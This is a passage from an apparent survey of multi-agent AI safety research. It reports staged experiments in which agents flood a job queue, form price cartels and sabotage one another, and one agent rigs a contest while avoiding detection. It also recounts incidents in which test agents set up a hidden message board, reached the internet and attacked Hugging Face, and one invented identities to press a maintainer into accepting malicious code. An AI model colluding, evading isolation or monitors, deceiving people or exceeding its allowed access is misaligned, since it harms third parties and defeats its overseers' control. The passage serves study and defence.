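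A simpler calculation shows why the gun post behaved differently. If everyone has three contacts, a new sharer has received the post from one of them and can pass it to the other two. When each of those two has an 82% chance of sharing it, each new sharer produces 1.64 more on average, so a cascade can grow from even a few sharers. With a 23% chance, the average is only 0.46, and the cascade soon dies out.

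Baumann and Starnini compared their forecasts with full simulations of 1,000 agents on three networks. Two were random, with an average of two and five contacts per agent, and the third had a few highly connected hubs. For each post and network, they ran 100 cascades from each of up to 12 starting fractions of sharers. The forecasts closely matched the final sizes of the cascades and the points at which a small increase in early sharers set off a large cascade. On the sparsest network, only the gun post was forecast to jump suddenly, reaching 73% of agents once about 1.6% had shared it at the start.

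A post about defunding the police and one about limiting migration spread slightly earlier than forecast. Sampling error may have contributed, because each measured probability had a standard error of up to 3.5 percentage points and small errors matter most near a tipping point.

Baumann and Starnini point out that a good match was to be expected, because their agents responded only to the post and the two numbers. The failures are more informative. When the researchers averaged the response over all values of k, their forecasts of cascade size on the hub network were off by 17 to 38 percentage points on average. For the gun post on the sparsest network, the averaged response gave a 45% chance of sharing, instead of 82%, when a third of the contacts had shared. In the three-contact example, that gives 0.9 further sharers instead of 1.64, so the cascade would wrongly be forecast to die out.

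Their plain average was crude. On the hub network, 94% of that average came from the 11% of agents with ten or more contacts. But even with better weighting, the forecasts were off by an average of at least 2.9 points for every post and network. Forecasts based on a response measured in one large group, as in De Marzo and colleagues' experiments, were also poor.

A single simulation takes far fewer queries than this method. One full run on the hub network needs roughly 6,000 queries at most, so the two million used for the measurement would be enough for more than 300 runs. The measurement is worthwhile for a tester who wants to compare many networks or starting points, because each further forecast needs no queries.

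### Agents that argue

Baumann and Starnini's agents saw a count of supporters but no arguments. *Physics of Agents* (El, Paeng and colleagues, 2026) studied more than 10,000 groups whose members explained their positions to one another. Most groups had 32 agents and ran for eight rounds. The agents either answered two-option maths questions or said whether they agreed with political statements. Each had its own expertise or personality, and the prompt grouped messages by whether they came from friendly or unfriendly contacts.

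The researchers' formula adds up the agent's own leaning, the pull of its friendly contacts and the weaker effect of its unfriendly ones, then converts the total into a probability. Given the current opinions, it predicted the next ones with 75–86% balanced accuracy, a score that gives equal weight to agents that change their minds and agents that don't. Given only the starting opinions, it scored 61–77% over the whole run, a useful but modest improvement on the 53–65% scored by assuming that no agent ever changed its mind.

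El and colleagues fitted the formula to changes they had already observed in groups, so its predictions are not forecasts from isolated agents. The formula did work on new questions and on kinds of network it had not been fitted to. It was better at predicting how often each type of outcome would occur, such as consensus or a lasting split, than at predicting individuals. The predicted shares were off by about three percentage points for maths and five for politics. Identical groups often ended differently when rerun, which limits how well anyone could forecast a single run.

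Discussion moved the groups towards the correct answer in maths, but in three of the four models it also moved political opinions to the right. A developer might want only the first effect, but both arise from the same kind of exchange.

### Influence or a shared bias?

If a group of copies of a model ends up agreeing, its members may have influenced one another, or each may have moved towards the model's default opinion. Yang (2026), in *When Is Emergent Consensus Real?*, distinguishes these cases by starting groups from different average opinions, on a scale from 0 to 100. If the final average rises point for point with the starting average, the agents are averaging their views. If the group ends in the same place wherever it starts, the agents have moved to the model's default opinion.

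On debatable subjects such as nuclear power, the four models tested mostly averaged the opinions in the group. On the claim that the Earth is flat, groups of Claude Opus 4.8 agents ended near zero wherever they started, while groups of Gemini 3.5 Flash agents stayed close to where they began. A further test ruled out the explanation that groups drift toward the bottom of the scale. When asked what percentage of the Earth's surface is water, groups of Qwen agents moved to about 71 whether they started at 15 or 90.

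Yang's second result is more troubling for forecasters. He measured how far an agent's opinion moved when one neighbour's opinion changed by one point. DeepSeek V4 Pro moved most, by 0.43 points, and Claude least, by 0.15. Yet in written discussions among six agents, Claude groups converged and DeepSeek groups stayed divided, the opposite of what these measurements would lead one to expect.

Measuring an agent's response to several written arguments at once worked better. Across 16 models, a stronger response correlated with a smaller final spread of opinion (r = −0.70), which accounts for about half of the variation. As with the number of contacts in Baumann and Starnini's study, the measurement has to reproduce the situation the agent will face in the group.

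### A theory with no population to test it on

Qian (2026), in *Information Limits and Attractor Dynamics in Economies of Frontier LLM Agents*, tested a formula derived from theory rather than measured responses, and published the predictions and pass marks before the runs. Twenty Claude Opus 4.8 agents repeatedly chose among 16 positions. They received a bonus at position 0, where the designer wanted them, and a competing reward that was highest at position 12. They also received a small reward for standing with their neighbours.

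The formula predicted that the group's average distance from position 0 would be proportional to the agents' spread times the strength of the reward, divided by the bonus. But it applies only while the agents remain spread out, and they bunched together in all 72 runs. None of the nine combinations of reward and bonus met the conditions for the test, so Qian considers the formula untested, not disproved. Two earlier attempts with a much smaller model had also failed to meet them. In one, the agents scattered as if they had not understood the payments.

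The Claude agents' behaviour was simpler. When the bonus exceeded the highest competing reward, all 20 stood on position 0 in every run. When it was lower, they usually gathered at or near position 12. Close to the boundary, the outcome could depend on chance. With a bonus of 6 and a highest competing reward of 8.4, seven of eight runs ended near position 12 and one near position 0. Raising the bonus to 6.5 made no clear difference, but cutting the highest competing reward to 2.4 brought every run to position 0. Qian labels this last comparison exploratory.

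These results are stronger evidence against theories that assume a smooth response than against measuring the response first. The prompt listed the payments, so a sharp switch is roughly what one would expect from agents that look for the best-paid position. A tester would probably have found the switch by measuring one agent under different payments, but near the boundary could at best have forecast the odds of each outcome.

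### Mixed groups, tools and long memories

Forecasting a group of different models requires at least one measured response per model. El and colleagues' formula predicted opinions about equally well for both halves of a 64-agent group that mixed GPT-5.6 Sol with DeepSeek V4 Flash. This is encouraging, but they again fitted the formula to group data. More measurements are needed if agents also respond to who is speaking. An agent with ten contacts can see between zero and ten supporters, so there are 11 cases to measure. If the contacts are four copies of one model and three copies each of two others, and the agent treats the models differently, there are 5 × 4 × 4 = 80 cases.

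Memory is a bigger obstacle. Flint and colleagues' 1,365 states would become about 1.4 million if agents remembered ten games instead of five, and 1.5 trillion if they remembered 20. Even with a memory of five games, Ashery and colleagues' original list of ten letters would give about ten billion states. If agents remembered weeks of free text, the tester would have to summarise that memory and guess which parts of it affect their decisions.

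None of the agents in these experiments used tools. An agent with tools can change what other agents see later, for example by editing a file they rely on. The measured response would then have to cover the state of the files as well as the agents' opinions, and the choice would rarely be between two options.

Baumann and Starnini suggest adding such details one at a time, first a separate response for each personality and then the agent's history, until forecasts match full simulations. For a complex system, it may be more practical to forecast one narrow decision, such as whether an agent accepts a claim that several others have repeated. The tester could use the forecast to find which group sizes and networks are close to a tipping point, then run the real agents in those.

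## Staging conflicts and markets for language-model agents

The behaviour of groups of agents with tools, private instructions and long memories is hard to predict from tests of a single agent, so testers also put such agents together in situations likely to cause trouble and watch what they do. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes several such situations, which the company's researchers built by hand and ran with groups of its own Claude agents.

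### Thirty agents and one branch name

In one experiment, agents had to get jobs through a system with limited capacity and had no other way to coordinate. They soon set up background programs that repeated their requests 30 times a second. In one run, the system received 2.4 million job requests and accepted 117, or about one in 20,500. The queue jammed because all the agents did this; if only one had, it would have gotten its own jobs done and caused little harm.

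Anthropic attributes this kind of failure to how alike the agents are. Copies of one model with similar instructions and tools tend to make the same choice at the same time, where different people would choose differently. In another experiment, 30 agents started work on a computer game at the same time, and 18 created a branch (a separate line of work on the code) with the same name, "mvp-game-loop". In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the others but all lose if everyone does, the agents all adopted the same strategy and betrayed one another in the same round.

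Such agreement makes failures larger without making individual mistakes more common. Suppose each of 30 agents makes a bad decision 10% of the time. On average, three go wrong, whether or not their mistakes coincide. If the mistakes are independent, the chance that more than half of the agents go wrong together is about four in a billion. If all 30 always decide alike, that chance is 10%.

A tester can look for some of these shared habits without running a group. Thirty separate runs of one agent with the same prompt would probably have revealed the favourite branch name. The flooded queue might have been harder to predict this way. The agents may have raised their rate in response to earlier refusals, and a single agent with an empty queue would not have been refused.

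Anthropic expects deployed agents to vary more, since they will have different histories and will not all be Claude models. Rerunning the job queue with a mixture of models would directly test Anthropic's explanation.

### Sellers who stopped undercutting

The pricing experiment used the Bertrand game, in which several sellers offer identical goods and buyers choose the cheapest. A rival can undercut anyone who charges more than cost, so in theory prices fall close to cost. Anthropic ran the game with three to eight agents. Each paid a wholesale price of 10 and tried to maximise its own profit.

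When the agents had a private channel, they began colluding almost immediately. One argued in the first round that "a price war just burns everyone's margin", and by the third round they had explicitly agreed on minimum prices. Anthropic then removed all direct communication, but the agents still matched one another's prices to the penny by reading the public list of offers. Anthropic counts this matching as collusion too.

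Matching prices alone would not prove collusion, because full competition would also bring every seller to the same price, just above cost. The useful measure is how far the price stays above cost. *Emergent Social Intelligence Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) used this measure in a test with three sellers, who each had a cost of 10, played for ten rounds and could message each other. The researchers counted a run as collusive if prices drifted upwards or if sales stayed at a price of 15 or more.

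One of five runs met this definition with a plain prompt. None of five did when the prompt added advice to value long-term returns, and three of five did when it also gave the sellers a patient, long-term personality. Huang and colleagues suspect that the personality encouraged collusion, but a difference as large as three runs to none would arise by chance about one time in six, so the experiment is too small to show that it did.

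Similarity between copies explains the jammed queue better than it explains the pricing results. Similarity may help a seller guess what the others will charge, but quite different sellers also have a reason to collude, because high prices are profitable.

### A vote that loses the decisive fact

Anthropic took its next test from research on human groups. In a *hidden-profile* task, the facts that every member knows favour the wrong option, while the facts that only one member knows favour the right one. Groups of four agents discussed a decision, such as whom to hire, and then voted.

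In 400 runs per model, groups of Mythos 5 agents chose the right option about 85% of the time. Groups of the other models did so 17% to 36% of the time, which is below the 50% expected from a coin toss. The margin of error is at most about five percentage points.

A single agent that had all the facts was right almost every time. This shows that the models could weigh the evidence once they had it, so the result is convincing as a collective failure. The group went wrong because members did not share the decisive facts, or mentioned them and then deferred to the apparent consensus.

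Making agents trust a lone dissenter more might fix this problem, but it could also make them easier to mislead. In another of Anthropic's experiments, an agent chose routes using reports from four scripted scouts, one of which lied at a fixed rate. The agent could catch the liar only by noticing contradictions between reports. Sonnet models' accuracy fell to 62% as that rate increased, while Mythos 5 stayed near 85%. An agent that trusts dissenters more would probably do worse on this test, so a tester who changes the agents to pass one of these tests should repeat the other.

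### Three agents with incompatible orders

Anthropic based its most elaborate scenario on something it had seen in real use. It asked three copies of a model to translate the same Python program, each into a different programming language. The copies worked on a shared machine for four hours and at first didn't know about each other. Anthropic ran the scenario 120 times per model.

With every model, the agents soon took one another's work for deliberate obstruction and began to sabotage it. They shut down one another's programs, cut off one another's access and disguised their own programs as somebody else's. Anthropic sorted the endings into four types: one agent won by force, all but one gave up, all agreed to a truce, or time ran out before the conflict ended. Most runs with the older models Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or ran out of time. With Mythos 5, 98% of runs ended in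 a truce. In many of the truces, agents apologised, removed their sabotage and asked for a human to step in.

The 98% figure measures only how the runs ended. In some of them, one Mythos 5 agent locked the others out and later restored their access, and the lockout might have harmed a company that depended on the server. Anthropic notes that more capable models can take forceful action sooner.

Agents also made some truces that their users had not agreed to. In several runs, Mythos 5 agents agreed to hold a performance contest between the three languages. One agent, working in Rust, looked for measures that would seem neutral but favour Rust, and reminded itself not to be caught doing so. The losers then gave up the work their users had asked for. This outcome still meets Anthropic's definition of a truce.

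Every run of the experiment began with a conflict, so the results show how agents respond to one but not how often such conflicts will occur in practice.

### One agent each, or one for everyone

Incompatible orders are an extreme case. More often, people's requests will compete for something scarce but leave room for compromise. In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026) used 77 such scenarios in four environments to compare teams in which each user had a separate agent against a single agent, the *coordinator*, that served all the users. The table covers three of the environments, for agents that ran Claude Opus 5 and could message one another.

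| What the users shared | What the score measures | One agent per user | One agent for everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| An overnight computing budget | Value of finished jobs, as a share of the best possible | 30% | 64% |
| A queue for merging code before a deadline | Value of merged code, as a share of the best possible | 81% | 92% |
| A fully booked clinic's calendar | Urgent patients seen in time, with the displaced patient rebooked | 70.5% | 84.3% |

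In the fourth environment, users placed a group order or booking, and one of them asked for something specific, such as only a side dish. The coordinator honoured the request about twice as often as the teams did.

The coordinator reads everyone's requests, an advantage that separate users may not be willing to give it. This advantage made little difference in the clinic scenarios when each patient gave all the relevant facts in one call, with teams of GPT-5.6-sol agents scoring 92.8% and the coordinator 96.8%. When the same kind of facts arrived over two to five calls, the teams fell to 56.9%, while the coordinator still scored 92.6%.

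More communication did not always help. In the clinic, teams of Opus 5 agents did better without direct messages (81.0%) than with them (69.5%), perhaps because they could still read shared patient notes. In the group orders, the request nearly always reached the agent responsible for ordering, but in a third to a half of cases that agent had not read it when it placed the order.

Paliskara and colleagues tested a fix for this by blocking the purchase until the agent had read its messages. When they reran the Opus 5 teams that had failed, 73% honoured the request with the fix, but 45% did so with no change. Without that control, they would have credited the fix with many successes that were due to chance.

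In the computing-budget scenarios, many agents did nothing. As teams grew from four to sixteen agents, the share of Sonnet 5 agents that ever acted fell from 66% to 10%. Adding a team lead, an extra agent with no jobs of its own, improved the result at every team size. Similarly, *Aligning AI Teams* (Jones, 2026) found that agents in teams building software or writing consulting proposals were less likely than a single agent to check whether the whole system was safe, and more likely to ignore a problem or treat it as someone else's responsibility. Putting one agent in charge of safety helped, but group chats and mutual criticism did not reliably help.

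Jones also found that the gap between teams and single agents showed no clear trend with model capability. Anthropic's Mythos Preview had the largest gap on one task and the smallest on another, so a good result on one task is weak evidence about other tasks.

A group's score can also hide behaviour that users would object to. In the computing-budget scenarios, GPT and Qwen agents stopped or shrank other users' jobs without those users' agreement about four to seven times per run. Runs with such interference usually scored higher than runs of the same scenario without it. In a milder example from Anthropic's game-building experiment, groups of 80 agents proposed 876 changes to the code with Sonnet 4.6 and 980 with Opus 4.6, but merged few of them. Newer models merged most of their changes, but Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview did so largely by keeping each agent to its own files, so a higher merge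 rate does not necessarily show better teamwork.

Paliskara and colleagues are releasing three of the environments, with 74 scenarios, as a benchmark called MAMUBench. Running all the scenarios once with a team of Opus 5 agents takes about 3.4 billion tokens. At their usual 20 runs per scenario, testing one model in one type of team would take about 68 billion tokens.

### Twenty researchers and six live agents

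All these experiments fix the situation in advance. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues instead set up six agents in a live laboratory in February 2026 and invited people to try to break them. Four agents ran Kimi K2.5 and two ran Claude Opus 4.6. They had email accounts, lasting memory and a chat server, and could run commands on their own machines. Twenty AI researchers spent two weeks interacting with them, sometimes as ordinary users and sometimes as attackers.

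In the first of the eleven resulting case studies, a researcher asked someone else's agent to keep a secret and then to delete the email containing the secret. The agent had no tool for deleting email, so after the researcher twice approved a more drastic solution, it reset its whole email account and lost access to its mail.

Shapira and colleagues used open-ended probing rather than estimating how often agents fail, arguing that it suits finding failures nobody has thought of. This is reasonable, but they also gave the agents far more freedom than the makers of the underlying software recommend, so some of the weaknesses may not appear in a more careful installation.

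The study is less informative about collective behaviour. The researchers saw unsafe practices spread from one agent to another, but people initiated most of the agents' actions, and the agents rarely acted on their own initiative even when told to. The email reset involved one agent and one person, and a test of that agent alone could have found it.

### How much of the search is automatic?

People still do most of the imaginative work. Paliskara and colleagues chose the four environments and decided what would count as a good outcome, although they used language models to help write every scenario, to judge whether one agent had consented to another's interference and to refine the fixes. They did not check the models' judgements of consent against human ones.

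*AgentBreeder* (Rosser and Foerster, 2025) automated a different part, the design of the group. Each design is a program that determines how several calls to a language model divide up a question, check one another's work and combine their answers. The search begins with seven designs written by people, including a debate. A language model then creates new ones by changing a good design or merging two.

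The program scores every design on two fixed sets of questions, one for capability and one for safety, and groups designs with similar code. Within each group, it creates new designs from those that no other member beats on one score without scoring lower on the other. This is a form of quality-diversity search, which MADRID also used.

When the search rewarded both capability and safety, the design it selected in one series answered 86% of the safety questions acceptably, compared with 41% for the best of the original seven designs. But it scored 62 on a reading test, compared with 78 for the best original design. Another evolved design reached 95% on safety, partly by refusing to answer. Rosser and Foerster detected this because they also measured helpfulness, which had fallen by 43%.

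Rosser and Foerster then reversed the safety score, so that the search rewarded capability and harmful answers. The most harmful design it found gave harmful answers 82% of the time, compared with 77% for the worst original design, a difference within the margin of error. They take this as a sign that combining models may weaken their defences more easily than it strengthens them. Their results hardly support that, since the search for safe designs moved the score by 45 points and the search for harmful ones moved it by five. However, the second search ran for only half as many generations.

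AgentBreeder varies the group but not its situation. Every group answers questions from a fixed list, with no rivals, shared budget or conflicting orders, so the search could not have found a price cartel or a jammed queue. Searching over situations as well would take a lot of computation. One run of a MAMUBench scenario takes about 46 million tokens on average. AgentBreeder created 200 candidates in 20 generations, and scoring that many on such a scenario would take about nine billion tokens even with one run each.

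### The scenario was chosen, the response was not

Staged experiments are open to the objection that they find only what researchers thought to stage. The objection has some force against Huang and colleagues, who built 15 scenarios around 15 expected failures and specified before the runs what would indicate each one. This prevents researchers from reinterpreting the results, but it also means that each scenario tests for only one failure.

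In one of these scenarios, agents A, B and C queue for a processor that is cheap for 20 hours. Each has a six-hour job followed by a four-hour job, so together they need 30 hours. An agent that finishes a job may move one other agent to the front of the queue. When these moves were free, A and C tended to promote each other and used all 20 hours (6 + 6 + 4 + 4), which left B with none. The researchers had noted that their rules gave A and C a reason to join forces, so the agents had mostly worked out what the rules rewarded, despite their striking remarks about gaining an ally.

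It is also debatable whether the alliance was a failure. If the agents had kept to the original queue, their three six-hour jobs would have taken 18 hours, leaving two hours, which is too short for a second job. After that, a second job would have cost $600, and each agent would have had only $500. No agent therefore completes both of its jobs under the original queue, while two do under the alliance. Huang and colleagues' measure counts only the alliance as a failure because it is based on whether agents have been shut out by others.

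Defenders of staged experiments can reply that the researchers chose the scenario but not the agents' response. Anthropic's three-language conflict supports this argument. The incompatible orders made a clash inevitable, but nobody had asked for the disguises, the apologies or the performance contest. The argument is weaker for a pricing game, in which an agent can do little except set a price and send a message. Agents with more freedom can behave in more unexpected ways, but that behaviour is harder to count. A tally of outcomes in the three-language conflict would have recorded the contest as another truce. Somebody had to read the agents' reasoning to notice that one agent was trying to rig the contest.

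The reply also doesn't help with situations that nobody stages. Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* describes cybersecurity tests at the UK AI Security Institute in which copies of Mythos 5 in separate runs coordinated through public code repositories. Some used accounts that other copies had created. A tester who thinks of each run as a separate experiment has no reason to stage a meeting between copies in different runs. OpenAI's agents also attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in a situation that nobody had staged.

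## A collective behaviour found too late: OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skill broke into Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI meant each agent to work alone, on its own task and in its own sealed-off virtual computer. But about 1,200 agents found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

The main public accounts are OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a longer technical report by OpenAI, and METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Staff from METR, which evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, another research organisation, worked together at OpenAI for six days, analysing the agents' messages and written reasoning.

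### Two months of warnings

Many of the agents had no internet access, but they could install software packages from an internal service called Artifactory. On 12 May, during training, an agent that was missing a file left a note there asking other agents for it. Others found such notes and added their own, and the service gradually became a message board.

| Date (2026) | What the agents did | What people noticed |
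|---|---|---|
| Late May | Used the board to help one another reach the internet | An internal team saw board activity and forbidden internet access |
| 26–27 June | Took control of Artifactory during a hacking test | A security alert led responders to the test and the board, but on-call staff advised that the test need not stop |
| 4–7 July | Overloaded Artifactory until it failed | OpenAI found the break-in, rebuilt the service and restarted the tests |
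| 8–13 July | Built a new board and attacked Hugging Face | Hugging Face shut the agents out, and disclosed the attack on 16 July |
| 13–19 July | Broke further into OpenAI's research systems | An alert on 19 July led OpenAI to the agents, and a day later it connected them with Hugging Face |

OpenAI's staff had therefore seen the board at least twice before the attack. But according to OpenAI, the leaders who handled the July outage did not realise it existed. They treated the problem as a security breach and erased the board only as a side effect of rebuilding the service. A day after the tests resumed, an agent started another board. METR found that the agent used its first message there to ask for help with a task it had judged impossible. Within a few hours, more than 50 agents were posting on the new board.

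The agents entered Hugging Face using passwords and keys that people had accidentally exposed online, together with previously unknown security flaws. They ran code on 41 production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. OpenAI says the incident did not affect its own customers' data.

### The test conditions

In the test, ExploitGym, an agent must attack a program through one specified weakness and retrieve a hidden piece of data, the "flag". The test has 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. These 198 made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. An unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed as a solved one.

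OpenAI had switched off the classifiers that normally block dangerous hacking work to measure the models' full ability. The models also ran without the instructions and automatic reviewer that OpenAI uses in its products. The Cooperative AI Foundation says OpenAI also deliberately chose not to run its chain-of-thought monitors, which check agents' written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, but OpenAI states only that they "did not run".

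OpenAI estimates that the monitoring it had in place by August would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face. This is plausible, since the agents wrote openly about what they were doing. But by August OpenAI knew what to look for, and an alert in June had reached people who let the test continue.

In preliminary experiments after the incident, OpenAI found that the models' tendency to attack outside systems could fall more than a hundredfold when they ran with its commercial software and instructions. The number of attackers would not necessarily have fallen in proportion, from 700 to seven. With fewer agents looking for shortcuts, perhaps none would have started a board, or one might have started it and drawn in many of the rest.

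### "Peers doing it"

Agents often recognised that the attack was outside their task. One acknowledged this in writing but added, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Another hesitated to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems until a fellow agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. It treated the message as permission, although the other agent had no authority to grant it.

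Some agents gave up their own chance of success for the group. METR describes recruiters that looked for agents with little of their computing budget left and pressed them to try experiments that would probably ruin those agents' own tasks. Recruiters also persuaded one agent with a large budget left, which concluded that the sacrifice was "rational".

OpenAI had trained its models to delegate work to one another through an official tool. It believes the models carried this habit over to situations where the tool was unavailable. It later reviewed a training run that contributed to the main model and found that the overall rate of unauthorised communication had stayed roughly constant, but serious cases, such as sharing data, had risen sharply. Searching for this pattern during training might have given an earlier warning than any test of the finished model.

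Of 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack, more than 90% joined it. Some agents instead called the attack unethical and left the board, and one vetoed a plan to email a real researcher for access to data. OpenAI also reports that agents sometimes took destructive action to stop a transfer of private data. METR found only three to six agents that considered alerting a human, and none that alerted one.

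The quotations may make peer pressure look more important than it was. METR used AI agents to classify why 100 agents joined during the busiest hour, allowing several reasons for each. By this classification, 97 sought information about the program that would score their work or access to it, and 89 sought solutions or records of earlier attempts. Only 21 mentioned helping peers or the group, and 25 had an assignment from another agent. METR did not check these classifications in detail, and an agent can be influenced by others without writing it down.

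The board also spread a mistaken belief, taken from the ExploitGym paper, that the scorer would check how an agent had obtained its flag. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check. The board's members took only hours to work out how to produce the correct flags, and they could have submitted them at once. Instead, they spent days trying to get past the check they expected, and that work led to the attack on Hugging Face.

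### Were the agents already cheating?

There is good evidence that the misbehaviour began before the agents were in contact. On 8 May, four days before the first note, an agent with an impossible spreadsheet task tried on its own to break through to the internet. OpenAI's training had sometimes rewarded this kind of probing, which became more common as training went on. The Cooperative AI Foundation points out that an agent was unlikely to find the board unless it was already looking for a way to cheat. The board may therefore have attracted agents that were already misbehaving more than it led others to misbehave.

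The incident does not fit Altmann and colleagues' definition of an emergent failure, in which every agent meets its own specification but the system as a whole fails. Many of these agents were already breaking their individual rules. The message board and the division of labour were still emergent behaviour, since no agent's instructions contained them.

A test of one agent with an impossible task would probably have exposed the cheating, and that could have been reason enough to stop. But it would not have shown what the agents could do together. For example, an agent's run ends when it submits its answer, so it cannot learn from how the answer is scored, but agents arranged on the board for others to get this information. METR believes the group reached several milestones that even a long-running agent could not have reached alone, though it is unsure how much of the cooperation helped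 and how much was a distraction.

A tester could separate the two explanations by giving the same agents the same tasks with and without a board, and by varying how many peers appear to have joined an attack. METR could not run the main model because OpenAI had restricted access to it after the incident.

### What is still unknown

OpenAI was still reviewing how its staff had handled the early signs when it published its findings on 26 August. METR's agreement with OpenAI excluded several of the questions that matter most for prevention: how the behaviour arose in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, how well the safeguards worked, and whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. METR also did not see OpenAI's report before publication, so it could not confirm its contents.

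The record of those few days is uncertain in places. A large share of the agents, including the main coordinators of the attack, stopped at the same moment early on 12 July, and METR does not know why. About 7% of the records it examined contained outputs that agents had faked, although all the fakes it found were small and obvious tests. There was too much material for people to read, so METR relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse it, a model that also accounted for about 5% of the agents in the attack. METR did not notice the model lying, but could not rule out that it had.

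### Safe members, unsafe group

The Cooperative AI Foundation argues that safety is often *non-compositional*, meaning that a group may lack a safety property that all its members have, or gain a dangerous ability that none of them has. It cites a result by Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond that a group of agents can resist correction even if each agent accepts it.

The foundation's clearest example is a spying campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025. A hacking group used Claude to split the campaign into harmless-looking subtasks and gave them to separate Claude agents. No single subtask revealed the plan, much as in Franco and Gershenson's example of two harmless programs that complete a dangerous one. People directed the campaign, so it was not emergent, but it shows why checking each agent's work separately can fail.

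In the Hugging Face attack, the members were less innocent, so the argument applies mainly to what the group added. The agents shared passwords, methods and encouragement, which may have let them succeed where each would have failed alone. But the evidence that groups hack better than individual agents is mixed. In one of Anthropic's staged experiments, coordinated agents found about as many vulnerabilities as independent ones when both processed the same amount of text. The foundation expects coordination to matter more in real attacks, where one agent's discovery can make another's possible.

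It also suggests that groups with ambitious goals are more likely to form, because such goals are harder to reach alone. OpenAI's agents did tend to seek help when they were stuck, but their goal, passing a test, remained modest.

### The British test

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had a smaller case in the same month. It ran a hacking challenge 122 times with seven models, and its *Incident Report* lists 19 unsanctioned actions in ten of those runs. Nine of these ten runs were among the 43 with Mythos 5, as Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) also states. The other was one of 35 runs with GPT-5.6 Sol.

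Agents in supposedly separate runs made contact through public messages on the code-hosting site GitHub. In these messages, one agent offered to work with others and explained how to reuse its accounts. The agents did not have to break out of anything to do this, because AISI had deliberately allowed internet access. Any public page that agents could edit was therefore a possible link between runs.

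The most serious behaviour did not depend on that link. One agent invented several identities to press the maintainer of a real software project into accepting malicious code, and the maintainer refused. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly et al., 2026) recreated the test in simulation to find out why the agent did this. Mythos 5 often decided, for invalid reasons, that its targets were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Other models gave similar results. Testers can look for these faults in a single agent.

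### What developers test now

Developers publish their test results in a *system card*, a document that accompanies a new model. In late August 2026, the Cooperative AI Foundation found only one multi-agent evaluation in such cards, apart from some basic tests of ability in the card for Claude Opus 5. The one evaluation was Vending Bench Arena, in which agents compete in business.

The arena has revealed real problems. After Anthropic trained Claude on business tasks and on resisting hostile agents, Claude formed illegal cartels, threatened rivals and refused to pay refunds in the arena. The behaviour disappeared when Anthropic left that training out of Opus 4.8. But the arena gives agents known rivals and a common market, so it would probably not have revealed that agents with unrelated tasks would look for one another.

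Tests of how bad ideas spread between agents can also be too reassuring. The foundation cites a 2026 study by Papadopoulos and colleagues that found this spread is currently easy to prevent, but the foundation suggests that the messages real groups of agents would invent may be hard to simulate.

OpenAI's own changes are mostly meant to catch such behaviour sooner. It now requires chain-of-thought monitoring whenever models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools in reinforcement learning or evaluations. For the most severe alerts, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI is also building training environments that teach models to distrust unauthorised instructions from other agents. In October, AISI (2026) reported extensive work on the security and monitoring of its evaluations.

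*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* recommends testing the assembled system, but an organisation first has to work out which agents belong to it. OpenAI's agents had different tasks and no official means of contact, so a list of teams would have missed them. OpenAI would have found Artifactory by listing everything that two agents could both read from and write to.
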